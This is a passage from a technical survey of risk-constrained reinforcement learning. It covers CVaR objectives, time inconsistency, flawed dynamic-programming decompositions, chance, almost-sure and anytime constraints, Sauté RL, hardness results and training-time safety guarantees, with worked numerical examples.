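The third theorem concerns modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, because a developer who knows the transition probabilities can work out which states allow a return and write the answer into the reward. But unless the modal part is redundant, no single reward gives the right ranking in every environment.

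A richer description of the state solves the problem in the second theorem. If the state includes the cost so far, the reward at each step can be the change in utility at that step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, so the ranking of policies is exactly right. With discounting, the state must also include the time. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception for environments in which each state can be reached by only one path, but object that the new reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment and would not transfer to another. This objection is weaker for a running total of cost, which the agent can calculate in any environment from the costs it incurs.

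For modal tasks, the state would have to include the transition probabilities, because a record of the past does not show what the agent could have done instead.

A richer state also cannot reproduce the full ranking for CVaR. CVaR is not the average of a utility, so the second theorem does not cover it. For any reward and any state, choosing between two policies by a fair coin toss gives an expected return halfway between theirs. In the safe/reckless example at α = 0.1, the always-safe policy has a CVaR of 0 and the always-reckless policy has one of 100. A coin toss between them also has a CVaR of 100, so it ties with the worse policy instead of falling halfway between the two. The same argument applies to a mean budget of 10, because being reckless in 10% of episodes is then better than always being safe or always being reckless.

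A richer state can still help find the best policy for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimizing CVaR over all decisions is equivalent to minimizing w + E[max(0, C − w)]/α over both decisions and w. For a fixed w, this objective is the average of a function of the total cost C, so a reward can express it once the state includes the running cost. The best w depends on the environment, so the algorithm has to search for it. With any fixed w, the objective misranks some policies, but it is never lower than the true CVaR. A policy whose objective value is within the budget therefore satisfies the CVaR limit, even if training has not found the best policy or the best w.

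## Learning a policy under a tail criterion

Training an agent to meet a CVaR limit is harder than training it to meet a limit on average cost. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the next state. An algorithm can then choose the best action in each state without knowing how the agent got there. The CVaR of a whole episode has no such equation, because the best action can depend on costs the agent has already incurred.

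### Why past costs matter

Suppose a robot's first step costs 50 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. Either way, the robot reaches the same state, where it can choose a careful action that costs 10 or a gamble that costs 80 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The gamble costs 8 on average. The table shows the results of each possible plan at α = 0.1.

| Plan for the second step | Average total cost | CVaR of total cost |
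|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 15 | 60 |
| Always gamble | 13 | 85 |
| Gamble only after a first cost of 0 | 13.2 | 78 |
| Gamble only after a first cost of 50 | 14.8 | 58 |

The last plan has the lowest CVaR. After a first cost of 50, the episode is already among the worst 10%, so the robot can only reduce the average cost within the tail, which the gamble does. After a first cost of 0, the careful action keeps the episode out of the tail, while the gamble might put it there. A policy that ignores the first cost has a CVaR of at least 60, even if it randomizes.

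The best plan is also time-inconsistent, meaning that the robot would abandon it partway through. The plan is to gamble after incurring the cost of 50. But if the robot then recalculates the CVaR of its remaining cost, the gamble scores 80 and the careful action scores 10, so it would choose the careful action.

### Adding past costs to the state

The remedy is to include past costs in the state. For a fixed threshold w in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the agent minimizes its average excess over w, so it only needs to know its current state and w minus the cost so far. Suppose w = 20. A robot that has incurred a cost of 50 is 30 over the threshold. The careful action would raise its excess to 40 and the gamble would raise it to 38 on average, so it gambles. For a robot with no cost so far, the careful action would cause no excess and the gamble would cause an average excess of 6, so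 it chooses the careful action.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proved in 2011 that some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining threshold z. After a step with cost c, z becomes (z − c)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for the discount on later costs. An algorithm can solve this enlarged problem for every z and then search for the best starting threshold. The main difficulty is that z is continuous, so the algorithm has to approximate it.

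### The dual decomposition and its error

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding a risk level y to the state instead of a threshold. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to approximate with a grid. Their method builds on a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of Σ p(s) ζ(s) CVaR_y(C | s), with y = αζ(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the next state is s, and the adversary in CVaR's dual form multiplies it by ζ(s), which is at most 1/α. The level y is the share of episodes passing through s that belong to the overall tail. In the robot example, y = 1 after a first cost of 50, and CVaR at level 1 is the mean, so the robot gambles. After a first cost of 0, y = 0, and CVaR at level 0 is the worst case, so the robot is careful.

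Chow and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm by letting the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They bounded the algorithm's error relative to the best possible policy and stated that a single run finds optimal policies for every α. Other researchers adopted the method, including some who used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the algorithm can fail to find the best policy, however fine its grid of risk levels. In the definition of CVaR, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary reweights the episodes. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose its action after seeing the risk level, which depends on the adversary's choice, so the agent has an advantage that no real policy has.

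For example, let α = 0.5. Half of episodes lead to a state with a fixed cost of 40. The other half lead to a state where a steady action costs 60 and a risky action costs 100 with probability 30% and nothing otherwise. The true CVaR is 60 for the steady action and 58 for the risky one, but the algorithm calculates 50. It assumes that the agent will take the steady action at risk levels below 0.5 and the risky action at levels above it. The adversary's best response to such an agent is to leave the level at 0.5 in both states. Both actions then have a CVaR of 60, and averaging this with the 40 from the other state gives 50. Because the two actions tie at that level, the algorithm may also return the suboptimal steady action.

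The formula remains correct for evaluating a policy that does not depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues also found that a similar method for entropic value at risk gave wrong values even for a fixed policy. They corrected it for evaluation, but it still fails when used to find the best policy. VaR has a valid decomposition by risk level. Their results do not affect methods that add the running cost to the state.

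Godbout and Durand explained the failure in 2025. They proved that for deterministic policies the calculated value is never worse than the true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values agree only if the algorithm can assign every history a risk level consistent with both the true tail and the policy's actions. In the 2023 counterexample, the algorithm assigns level 0.5 to a state and chooses an action for that level. With that action, the episodes that pass through the state make up the worst half of all episodes, so the level should be 1. At level 1, the policy would choose a different action.

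Godbout and Durand also showed that no single policy of this kind can be optimal for every α. In the same counterexample, starting at α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 leads to level 0.5 in the same state, but each starting value requires a different action there. This removes one of the method's main attractions, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

### An exact method with step-by-step rewards

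The threshold method from 2011 is correct but has practical problems, which *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove. The original method gives the agent no feedback until the end of the episode. Its update rule also converges to the right answer only from a restricted set of starting estimates. Among bounded value functions, the rule's only solution is zero everywhere, which doesn't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

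Muni and colleagues charge the agent at each step for the increase in its excess over the threshold:

charge = max(0, c − z) − max(0, −z)

With a threshold of 20 and no discounting, a robot that incurs costs of 50 and then 80 is charged 30 and then 80, instead of 110 at the end. The total is the same, so the best policy does not change. The new update rule is a contraction on all bounded value functions. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the rule converges from any bounded starting estimate.

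The algorithm still has to round z to a grid. If the grid spacing is Δ, the error in the optimal CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1−γ)α)

The factor 1/α appears because CVaR divides the average excess by α. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, an error of at most 1 requires a spacing of about 0.001. If each step's cost is at most 1, z can range from −100 to 100, so the grid needs about 200,000 values for every state. At α = 0.01 it needs ten times as many. If costs are never negative, rounding pessimistically also guarantees that the resulting policy's true CVaR is no higher than the calculated one.

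Muni and colleagues tested two algorithms on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid while avoiding craters. One was given the transition probabilities, and the other, a form of Q-learning, learned from experience. Both used 5,000 threshold values. At small α, both produced policies with a better CVaR than a policy trained for average return, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. One run of either algorithm covers every α, because changing α changes only the starting threshold. They did not test the algorithms with neural networks, which most robots would need.

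### CVaR of the episode and CVaR at each step

Everything so far concerns static CVaR, which applies once to the total cost of an episode. Nested CVaR, which applies again at each step, has an ordinary Bellman equation and is time-consistent. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), earlier work showed that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that repeat a static measure in this way.

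Static and nested CVaR can rank policies differently. In the robot example, the plan to gamble only after a cost of 50 has the lowest static CVaR, 58. Its nested CVaR is 130, because the calculation takes the tail of the gamble and then the tail of the first step. Always being careful scores 60 on both measures, so an agent trained on nested CVaR would prefer that policy.

Nested CVaR is usually more cautious than static CVaR, but an upper bound on nested CVaR does not guarantee the same bound on static CVaR. Suppose half of all episodes lead to a state where the cost is always 50, and the other half lead to a state where the cost is 100 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, both states have a CVaR of 50, so the nested CVaR is 50. But the worst 10% of all episodes consist of the 2.5% that cost 100 and another 7.5% that cost 50, so the static CVaR is 62.5.

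CVaR can also be applied to the cost of a single period in a system that runs continuously. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimize the average cost of the worst periods once the system has reached a steady state. This suits an operator who wants to limit how often a machine has expensive days and how expensive they are. It does not distinguish isolated bad days from consecutive ones, which could be far more dangerous if damage accumulates. A developer who wants to limit the worst episodes needs a guarantee on the static CVaR of an episode's total cost.

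### How much data the tail requires

In a batch of 50 episodes, only five belong to the worst 10%, and on average only half an episode belongs to the worst 1%. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, calculate how many samples a planning algorithm needs. Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions and exploring the promising ones further. Their version also penalizes actions whose estimated CVaR is above the budget. For K cost limits and costs between 0 and 1, their theorem requires

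N ≥ 4 log(2K/η) / (α²ε²)

visits to each decision point. If the measured CVaR is within the budget after that many visits, the true CVaR exceeds the budget by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − η. With one limit, η = 5% and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,500 visits at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. It is about 148,000 at α = 0.1 and 15 million at α = 0.01. These figures apply to a total cost on a scale from 0 to 1. If the total can reach H, the same absolute error requires H² times as many samples.

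An error in the average excess becomes 1/α times as large in the CVaR, so a bound on the number of samples needed that uses only the range of costs grows as 1/α². The number actually needed can grow more slowly, because the excess is zero in most episodes and so varies less. Tangri and Calliess show that, under some regularity conditions, the variance of a CVaR estimate relative to its squared size scales as 1/(αN). By that measure, moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% requires ten times as many episodes rather than a hundred.

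Zhang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm's regret over T simulations grows no faster than √(T log T), about the same rate as for ordinary tree search. This regret counts only lost return, not tail cost, so the bound does not limit violations during the search. A second version of the algorithm accounts for decision points with few visits by adding a safety margin to the estimated CVaR. The margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.

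### Learning only from the worst episodes

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making actions from good episodes more likely and actions from bad episodes less likely. When the goal is to maximize the CVaR of the return, the gradient uses only the worst fraction α of episodes. Ignoring the other episodes wastes most of the data and can prevent the agent from learning to succeed at all, a problem researchers call "blindness to success".

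Suppose a robot earns 100 when it reaches a goal and nothing otherwise, and early in training it succeeds in 5% of episodes. At α = 0.1, every episode in the tail has a return of zero. A small increase in the success rate leaves the CVaR at zero, so the gradient is also zero, and the robot gets no signal to repeat its successes until it fails in fewer than 10% of episodes. Muni and colleagues mention two workarounds from earlier research, which are capping high returns and introducing risk aversion gradually during training.

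Constrained methods can avoid this problem by maximizing average return and applying CVaR only to cost. The agent then learns about reward from all episodes, although it still estimates tail cost from only a few of them.

### Estimating the tail with neural networks

Yang and colleagues introduced worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) in 2021. It extends soft actor-critic, which trains a policy network together with critic networks that estimate future reward. WCSAC adds a critic for the distribution of future cost, averages the worst fraction α of that distribution, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize the policy when that average exceeds the cost budget.

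One version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong in the tail. Tangri and Calliess found that trained policies exceeded their budgets about two million times as often as a normal distribution would predict on one simulated task, and about 30,000 times as often on another. A later version learns the quantiles of the distribution instead. In both versions, the critic estimates the cost from the current state onward, so the algorithm cannot represent plans like the best one in the robot example unless the state includes past costs.

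Risk aversion can also stop an agent from exploring. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2 but costs 20 when a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. With a budget of 5 and α set to 0.05, both routes meet the budget on average, but only the long one meets it under the tail criterion. When the chance of a guard was 10%, WCSAC found the long route in only three of ten runs. McCarthy and colleagues attribute its failures to overestimating the cost of the long route, which left agents stuck, taking neither route.

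Optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC) trains several cost critics and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. When exploring, the agent favors actions whose reward might be high and whose tail cost might be low. ORAC found the long route in eight of ten runs with a 10% chance of a guard, and in all ten with a 15% chance, compared with six for WCSAC.

The results were closer on two standard robot tasks with a budget of 10. At α = 0.25, ORAC's measured CVaR was 10.0 when the robot had to reach a goal and 12.7 when it had to press buttons, compared with 10.6 and 11.4 for WCSAC. Both methods exceeded the budget on the button task. ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, because it deliberately tries actions whose cost is uncertain.

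Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, avoid estimating the tail directly. The developer specifies a safe reference distribution of episode costs, including how many episodes may exceed the budget. The algorithm measures how far recent costs depart from this reference, using a statistic called the kernelized Stein discrepancy. It then calculates

certificate = risk under the reference + λ × discrepancy

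where λ sets how strict the test is. If the certificate is within its limit, the next update increases reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost. Reward and cost never compete within one update, as they do in methods that penalize cost with a Lagrange multiplier.

An update provably keeps the risk within its limit, with high probability, if λ is large enough for the size of the policy change. The required λ is inversely proportional to a measure of the discrepancy, so it becomes very large when the costs nearly match the reference, unless the update is very small. The algorithm also clips every episode's cost at the budget. With a budget of 25, costs of 26 and 2,600 both count as 25, so the guarantee can limit how often episodes exceed the budget but not by how much.

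In tests with this budget on a task where a robot had to reach a goal, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within the limit late in training. A method that models the tail with extreme value theory kept 98.8% within the limit, and CPO kept 25.8%. In the episodes that met the limit, the average return was 9.8 for SteinGate, 3.7 for the extreme-value method and 19.2 for CPO.

### From mean and variance to a tail probability

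Cantelli constrained policy optimization, which Tangri and Calliess call Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the budget d. A limit of α on this probability is the same as requiring VaR at tail fraction α to be at most d. Checking it directly means counting rare violations, so Canary uses the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost instead. If μ is below d, Cantelli's inequality gives

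Pr(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

To derive it, let t = d − μ and choose any u ≥ 0. Whenever C reaches d, the quantity (C − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². Its average is σ² + u², so by Markov's inequality the probability that C reaches d is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². Setting u = σ²/t minimizes this bound and gives the result.

Canary therefore requires μ ≤ d and

B(π) = (1/α − 1)σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0

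At α = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. This is the tightest rule possible using only the mean and variance, but it excludes many policies that would meet the 2% limit.

This strictness helps against large disasters, because they increase the variance with the square of their size. If cost is never negative, a VaR limit at α = 0.02 allows a cost of ten times the budget in 2% of episodes, a CVaR limit in 0.2%, and the Cantelli constraint in about 0.02%.

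To train with this constraint, the algorithm has to express the average of C² as a sum over steps. It does this by adding the running cost to the state, as the threshold method does for CVaR. It can then predict the effect of a policy change with surrogates like those in CPO, and Theorem 4.1 of the paper bounds the error. If the surrogates satisfy the constraints and the policy stays within a trust region of size δ, the new policy satisfies

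B(π′) ≤ [√(2δ) γ / (1−γ)²] × [(1/α − 1)A₂ + 2dA + 2AM/α]

A is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage, as in CPO's bound, and A₂ is the same quantity for the squared cost. M is the current policy's expected cost plus A/(1−γ). The three terms cover errors in predicting the average of C², the mean μ, and μ². The theorem also gives the same limit on the new policy's expected cost as CPO's bound.

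The factor 1/(1−γ)² makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.02, a current expected cost of 10 and A = 1, the last term alone allows B to reach about 15 million. If each step costs at most 1, B cannot exceed 122,500 under any policy, so the theorem's bound adds no restriction. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the factor about a hundred times larger, and M grows as well. The experiments used undiscounted costs, which correspond to γ = 1, where the bound is infinite.

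The theorem also assumes exact values for the mean, the variance and the advantages. Tangri and Calliess argue that Canary's estimates are more stable than those of CVaR methods when α is small. The relative variance of Canary's estimates scales as 1/(fN), where f is the fraction of episodes with any cost, so it does not depend on α if most episodes have some cost. This result assumes the costs are not too unevenly distributed. Like CPO, Canary can miss rare disasters. If no episode in a batch has any cost, the measured variance is zero and the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

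The experiments allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the budget. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot had to run fast on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent had to cross a small grid while avoiding icy tiles. The table shows averages from the second half of training, over 30 runs. This version of CPO constrains the measured frequency of violations, and CVaR-CPO constrains CVaR.

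| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs that met the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
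| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task but earned less reward than both of these methods. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 of its runs settled on policies that did not satisfy the Cantelli constraint, but 56 of them still met the 2% limit because the inequality is far from tight for the costs in these tasks. Neither the inequality nor Theorem 4.1 guarantees that these policies meet the limit, so the evidence that they do is their measured violation rate.

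## Limits that hold in each episode: chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints

Canary imposes a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the budget. A stricter constraint requires every episode to stay within the budget. Both rule out many policies that a limit on average cost allows, but the agent generally has to track past costs, and finding the best policy is usually much harder.

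### Four kinds of limit

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) formally defines the four limits in the table, where p is the permitted probability of a violation.

| Limit | Requirement | What a policy may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Incur a cost of 100d in 1% of episodes |
| Chance | Pr(C > d) ≤ p | Incur any cost at all in a fraction p of episodes |
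| Almost-sure | Pr(C ≤ d) = 1 | Incur a cost of d in every episode |
| Anytime | With probability 1, the running total is at most d after every step | Incur a cost of d in every episode, but never exceed d partway through |

The table lists the limits from weakest to strongest, except that a chance constraint and an expected-cost limit do not imply each other, though an almost-sure limit implies both. In the safe/reckless example, with a budget of 10, a chance constraint with p = 1% allows the reckless action in 1% of episodes, and the expected-cost limit allows it in 10%. If the reckless action cost a million instead of 100, the chance constraint would still allow it in 1% of episodes, but the expected-cost limit would allow it in only 0.001%.

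Anytime and almost-sure limits differ only if cost can be negative. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL* that a running total of nonnegative costs never falls, so a total that is within the budget at the end was within it throughout. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car's fuel, where refueling is a negative cost. Suppose a car sets out with a full 50-liter tank and needs 60 liters to reach a stop that adds 30. The final total would be 30, within the budget of 50, but the car would run out of fuel before the stop.

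### When an average is a probability

If the cost of an episode is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. An expected-cost limit of 0.001 is then a chance constraint with p = 0.001. The weakness of averages therefore depends on how the designer defines cost. With a cost of 0 or 1 in the safe/reckless example, the budget would have to be written as 0.1 instead of 10, which makes the permitted rate of disasters obvious. However, this definition assigns the same cost to every disaster, however severe.

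If the budget is zero and cost is never negative, a constraint on average cost is equivalent to an almost-sure constraint, because the average can be zero only if an episode's cost is zero with probability one.

The agent's state must record whether a disaster has already happened so that it is penalized only once. For a chance constraint on total cost, the state must include the running total, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 at the end of the episode if the total is over the limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise lets the policy depend on information about the episode so far.

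Developers often penalize every unsafe step instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use this penalty to limit the probability of an unsafe episode. Every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so if the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most p, the probability of an unsafe episode is also at most p.

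The per-step limit is stricter than the chance constraint. Suppose a robot leaves its safe area in 1% of episodes and stays outside for 50 steps each time. It meets a 1% chance constraint, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is fifty times the per-step limit. To meet that limit, it could leave the safe area in only 0.02% of episodes.

Discounting weakens the guarantee this conversion gives. If training discounts the unsafe steps and scales the budget to match, the upper bound on the violation probability is multiplied by the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. For 500 steps, this factor is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999 and about 30 at γ = 0.99, so at γ = 0.99 a 1% limit guarantees only that the probability is at most 30%. Dividing the budget by the same factor restores the original limit but makes training more conservative.

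### Using up the permitted probability

An agent may choose an action that is certain to fail if a chance constraint allows it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first uses no energy and always ends in an unsafe state, while the second uses one unit and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the policy that uses the least energy chooses each action half the time and is safe in exactly 25% of episodes, although always choosing the second action would make it safe in 50%. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 60%, the standard controller sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy.

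Schmid and colleagues propose counting energy use only in safe episodes, because saving battery power is of no use if the drone crashes. With this change, successful deliveries in the simulation used an average of 19.7 units of energy instead of 21.8. The change removes the reward for failing but does not reward extra safety. In the two-action example, the policies with 25% and 50% safety are equally good under the new objective.

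A chance constraint also gives the agent no reason to limit harm once an episode is over budget. In an example by McMahan and Zhu, the first step exceeds the budget with exactly the permitted probability, and the excess can be arbitrarily large. In those episodes, the best policy then takes a rewarding but costly action, because the extra cost does not change the probability of a violation.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

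*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where damage comes in single units and every episode must have at most d units, with probability one. It shows that stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, can miss the best return achievable within this limit. In its example, moving left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state, while moving right ends the episode. With d = 5, the best policy moves left five times and then right. A stationary policy that moves left with any positive probability might do so six times in a row, so the only stationary policy that meets the limit always moves right and earns nothing.

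If the limit applied to average damage instead, a stationary policy could move left with probability 5/6. Its average reward and average damage would both be 5, the same as for the counting policy. But a third of its episodes would have more than 5 units of damage, and 2.6% would have 20 or more.

The remedy is to add the remaining budget K, which starts at d and falls by one with each unit of damage, to the state. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent needs no other memory. They also show how to compute k(s,a), the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can safely take action a in state s:

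k(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [ D(s,a,s′) + min over a′ of k(s′,a′) ]

D(s,a,s′) is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum is for the worst possible next state, and the minimum is for the safest action the agent can then take. In the example, moving left requires a budget of 1 and moving right requires 0. The algorithm sets every k to zero and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. It has to start from zero because the equation has other solutions, such as the correct values with 1 added to each.

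During an episode, the agent may take an action only if K is at least k(s,a). *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains agents from fixed data sets, also makes the set of safe states depend on the remaining budget.

The equation contains no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a certain one. To learn k, an agent only needs to find out which transitions are possible. If every possible transition has probability at least μ, then

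N ≥ log(2S²A/η) / μ

samples of each action in each state are enough, with probability at least 1 − η. For ten states, five actions and η = 5%, this is about 990 samples if μ is 1%, but 9.9 million if μ is one in a million. If a possible accident never appears in the data, the algorithm may set k too low, and the guarantee then fails.

### Sauté RL and its penalty

Sauté RL applies a similar idea to costs of any size and to neural networks. The state includes the remaining budget z, which becomes (z − c)/γ after a step with cost c. Bäuerle and Ott's method updates its CVaR threshold in the same way. The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least zero and an infinite penalty once z is negative. Any policy with a positive probability of violating the limit then has an infinite expected penalty, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty meets the limit almost surely.

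A neural network cannot train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large constant penalty n at each step after the budget runs out. The optimal value approaches the value for an infinite penalty as n grows. For any fixed n, however, an agent may accept a small chance of violation in return for enough reward. The budget can't recover once it runs out, and every action then incurs the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to limit further harm.

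Choosing a very large n does not solve the problem. In a task where the agent balances a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training.

The Sauté RL paper added its method to three standard algorithms and tested the resulting policies on a simpler pendulum task. All their test episodes stayed within the budget, while some episodes with CPO and Lagrangian methods exceeded it. The paper describes its policies as safe with probability one, but 100 test episodes without a violation can only rule out violation rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. On the double pendulum, the methods that limit average cost produced policies that were cautious from some starting positions and risky from others. In a harder navigation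 task, a few of Sauté RL's episodes also exceeded the budget.

A developer can change the budget after training by changing the initial value of z. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 also worked at budgets of 40 and 80. Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training.

### When no policy can meet the limit

An almost-sure limit is impossible to meet if every action in the starting state requires more than the available budget, which can easily happen in a noisy environment. If every step carries even a tiny risk of one unit of damage, whatever the agent does, an episode of 1,000 steps requires a budget of 1,000. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can guarantee that a drone won't crash. The designer then has to accept a chance constraint or change the system, for example by keeping the drone indoors.

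When no policy can satisfy the limit, McMahan and Zhu's exact method reports that the problem is infeasible. Sauté RL with a finite n still returns a policy, and the developer has to find out by testing that it violates the limit.

### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

McMahan and Zhu proved that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item. Taking it earns its value as reward and adds its weight to the cost, so the best policy solves the knapsack problem.

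With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose the agent must count each number in a list against one of two budgets, each equal to half the list's total. It can stay within both only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. Accepting less reward does not help, because the policy must still meet both budgets.

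Anytime constraints are simpler than expected-cost limits in one respect, because the agent never needs to randomize to act optimally. If a randomized policy meets the limit with probability one, every action it might take keeps the agent within the limit, so the agent can pick the best of those actions.

The exact algorithm adds the running cost to the state and solves an ordinary Markov decision process. The number of possible running costs can double with each step, and a test with 15 steps took about a minute. McMahan and Zhu therefore give an approximation that rounds costs down to a grid. With a grid spacing of ε/H, where H is the number of steps, its policy earns at least the optimal return and exceeds the budget by at most ε. In a test with 100 steps, the approximation took about two seconds when allowed to exceed the budget by 10%. It is efficient when the number of budgets is fixed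 and no single cost is extremely large.

If the policy must never exceed its budget d, the developer can run the approximation with a budget of d − ε. The policy then meets the original limit, but its return might be much lower. For example, if the only rewarding action uses exactly d, even a slightly smaller budget rules it out. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the two versions had similar returns.

McMahan's 2025 paper extends approximation to chance constraints, for which no polynomial-time method was known, and to combinations of different limits. For a chance constraint, the agent keeps track of its permitted failure probability and divides it among the possible next states. If p is 1% and two next states are equally likely, it could allow 2% in the harder one and none in the other. The algorithm rounds these allowances to a grid to keep the number of choices manageable.

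The policy earns at least the optimal return, but both parts of the chance constraint become looser:

Pr(C > d + ε) ≤ p + ε

If p is 0.1% and ε is 1%, the policy may fail eleven times as often as intended, so ε must be small compared with p. For a single constraint, the bound on the running time grows as H⁷S⁶A/ε³. With ten states, ten steps, five actions and ε = 0.001, the bound is 5 × 10²² operations, ignoring constants and the extra states needed to track cost. The problem is therefore not exponentially hard to approximate, but the guarantee is far from practical.

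### Limiting unsafe episodes during training

Robust safe gradient flow (RSGF) limits constraint violations while a neural network is learning. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés developed it for constraints on expected cumulative cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues later extended it to other constraints, including one on the probability of an unsafe episode.

Let v be the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit, such as its probability of an unsafe episode minus p. From a batch of N episodes, the algorithm estimates v, the gradient b of v, and the gradient g of the return. It then finds the change u closest to g that satisfies

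ρv + b·u + (β/2)|u|² ≤ 0

and adds hu to the network's parameters, where h is the step size. The developer chooses the positive constants ρ and β. If no u satisfies the condition, the algorithm ignores the return and moves in the direction that reduces v.

To see why this works with exact estimates, suppose b changes by at most L times the change in the parameters. The new violation is then at most v + h b·u + (L/2)h²|u|², and the condition on u gives

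v_new ≤ (1 − ρh)v − (h/2)(β − Lh)|u|²

If h is less than both 1/ρ and β/L, the last term cannot increase the violation. In one update, a policy within its limit therefore uses at most a fraction ρh of its remaining margin, and a policy over its limit reduces its excess by at least that fraction.

Proposition 2 of the paper covers estimates with errors. It allows a bias of up to e in the estimate of v and up to e′ in each component of b. These biases matter because standard algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the experiments use, often accept some bias in return for less noise. Let m be the number of parameters, and suppose every single-episode estimate of v and of each component of b lies between −1 and 1. If

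N ≥ 2m log(4m/η) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − Kη, every policy during K updates satisfies

v_t ≤ Π_t v₀ + (1 − Π_t)E

E = e + ε + (√m e′ + ε)² / (2ρ(β − Lh))

Here v₀ is the initial violation and Π_t is (1 − ρh)ᵗ for a constant step size. A policy that starts within its limit never exceeds it by more than E. If the first policy is over the limit, the excess shrinks exponentially toward E. The proposition also requires that the condition on u can be satisfied at every update.

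More episodes reduce ε but not the bias. For a network with 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 in each gradient component gives √m e′ ≈ 0.32. If ρ(β − Lh) = 1, this alone adds about 0.05 to E, so a 1% limit on unsafe episodes becomes 6%. A developer could compensate by tightening the limit by E, but here that would put it below zero. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, the proposition requires about 44 billion episodes for every update.

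The confidence also falls in proportion to the number of updates. With η = 0.0001, it is 90% after 1,000 updates and zero after 10,000. Reducing η fixes this with only a small increase in N, because N depends on η only through its logarithm. Even when the guarantee holds, each policy may have unsafe episodes with probability up to p + E.

### Humanoid and drone tests

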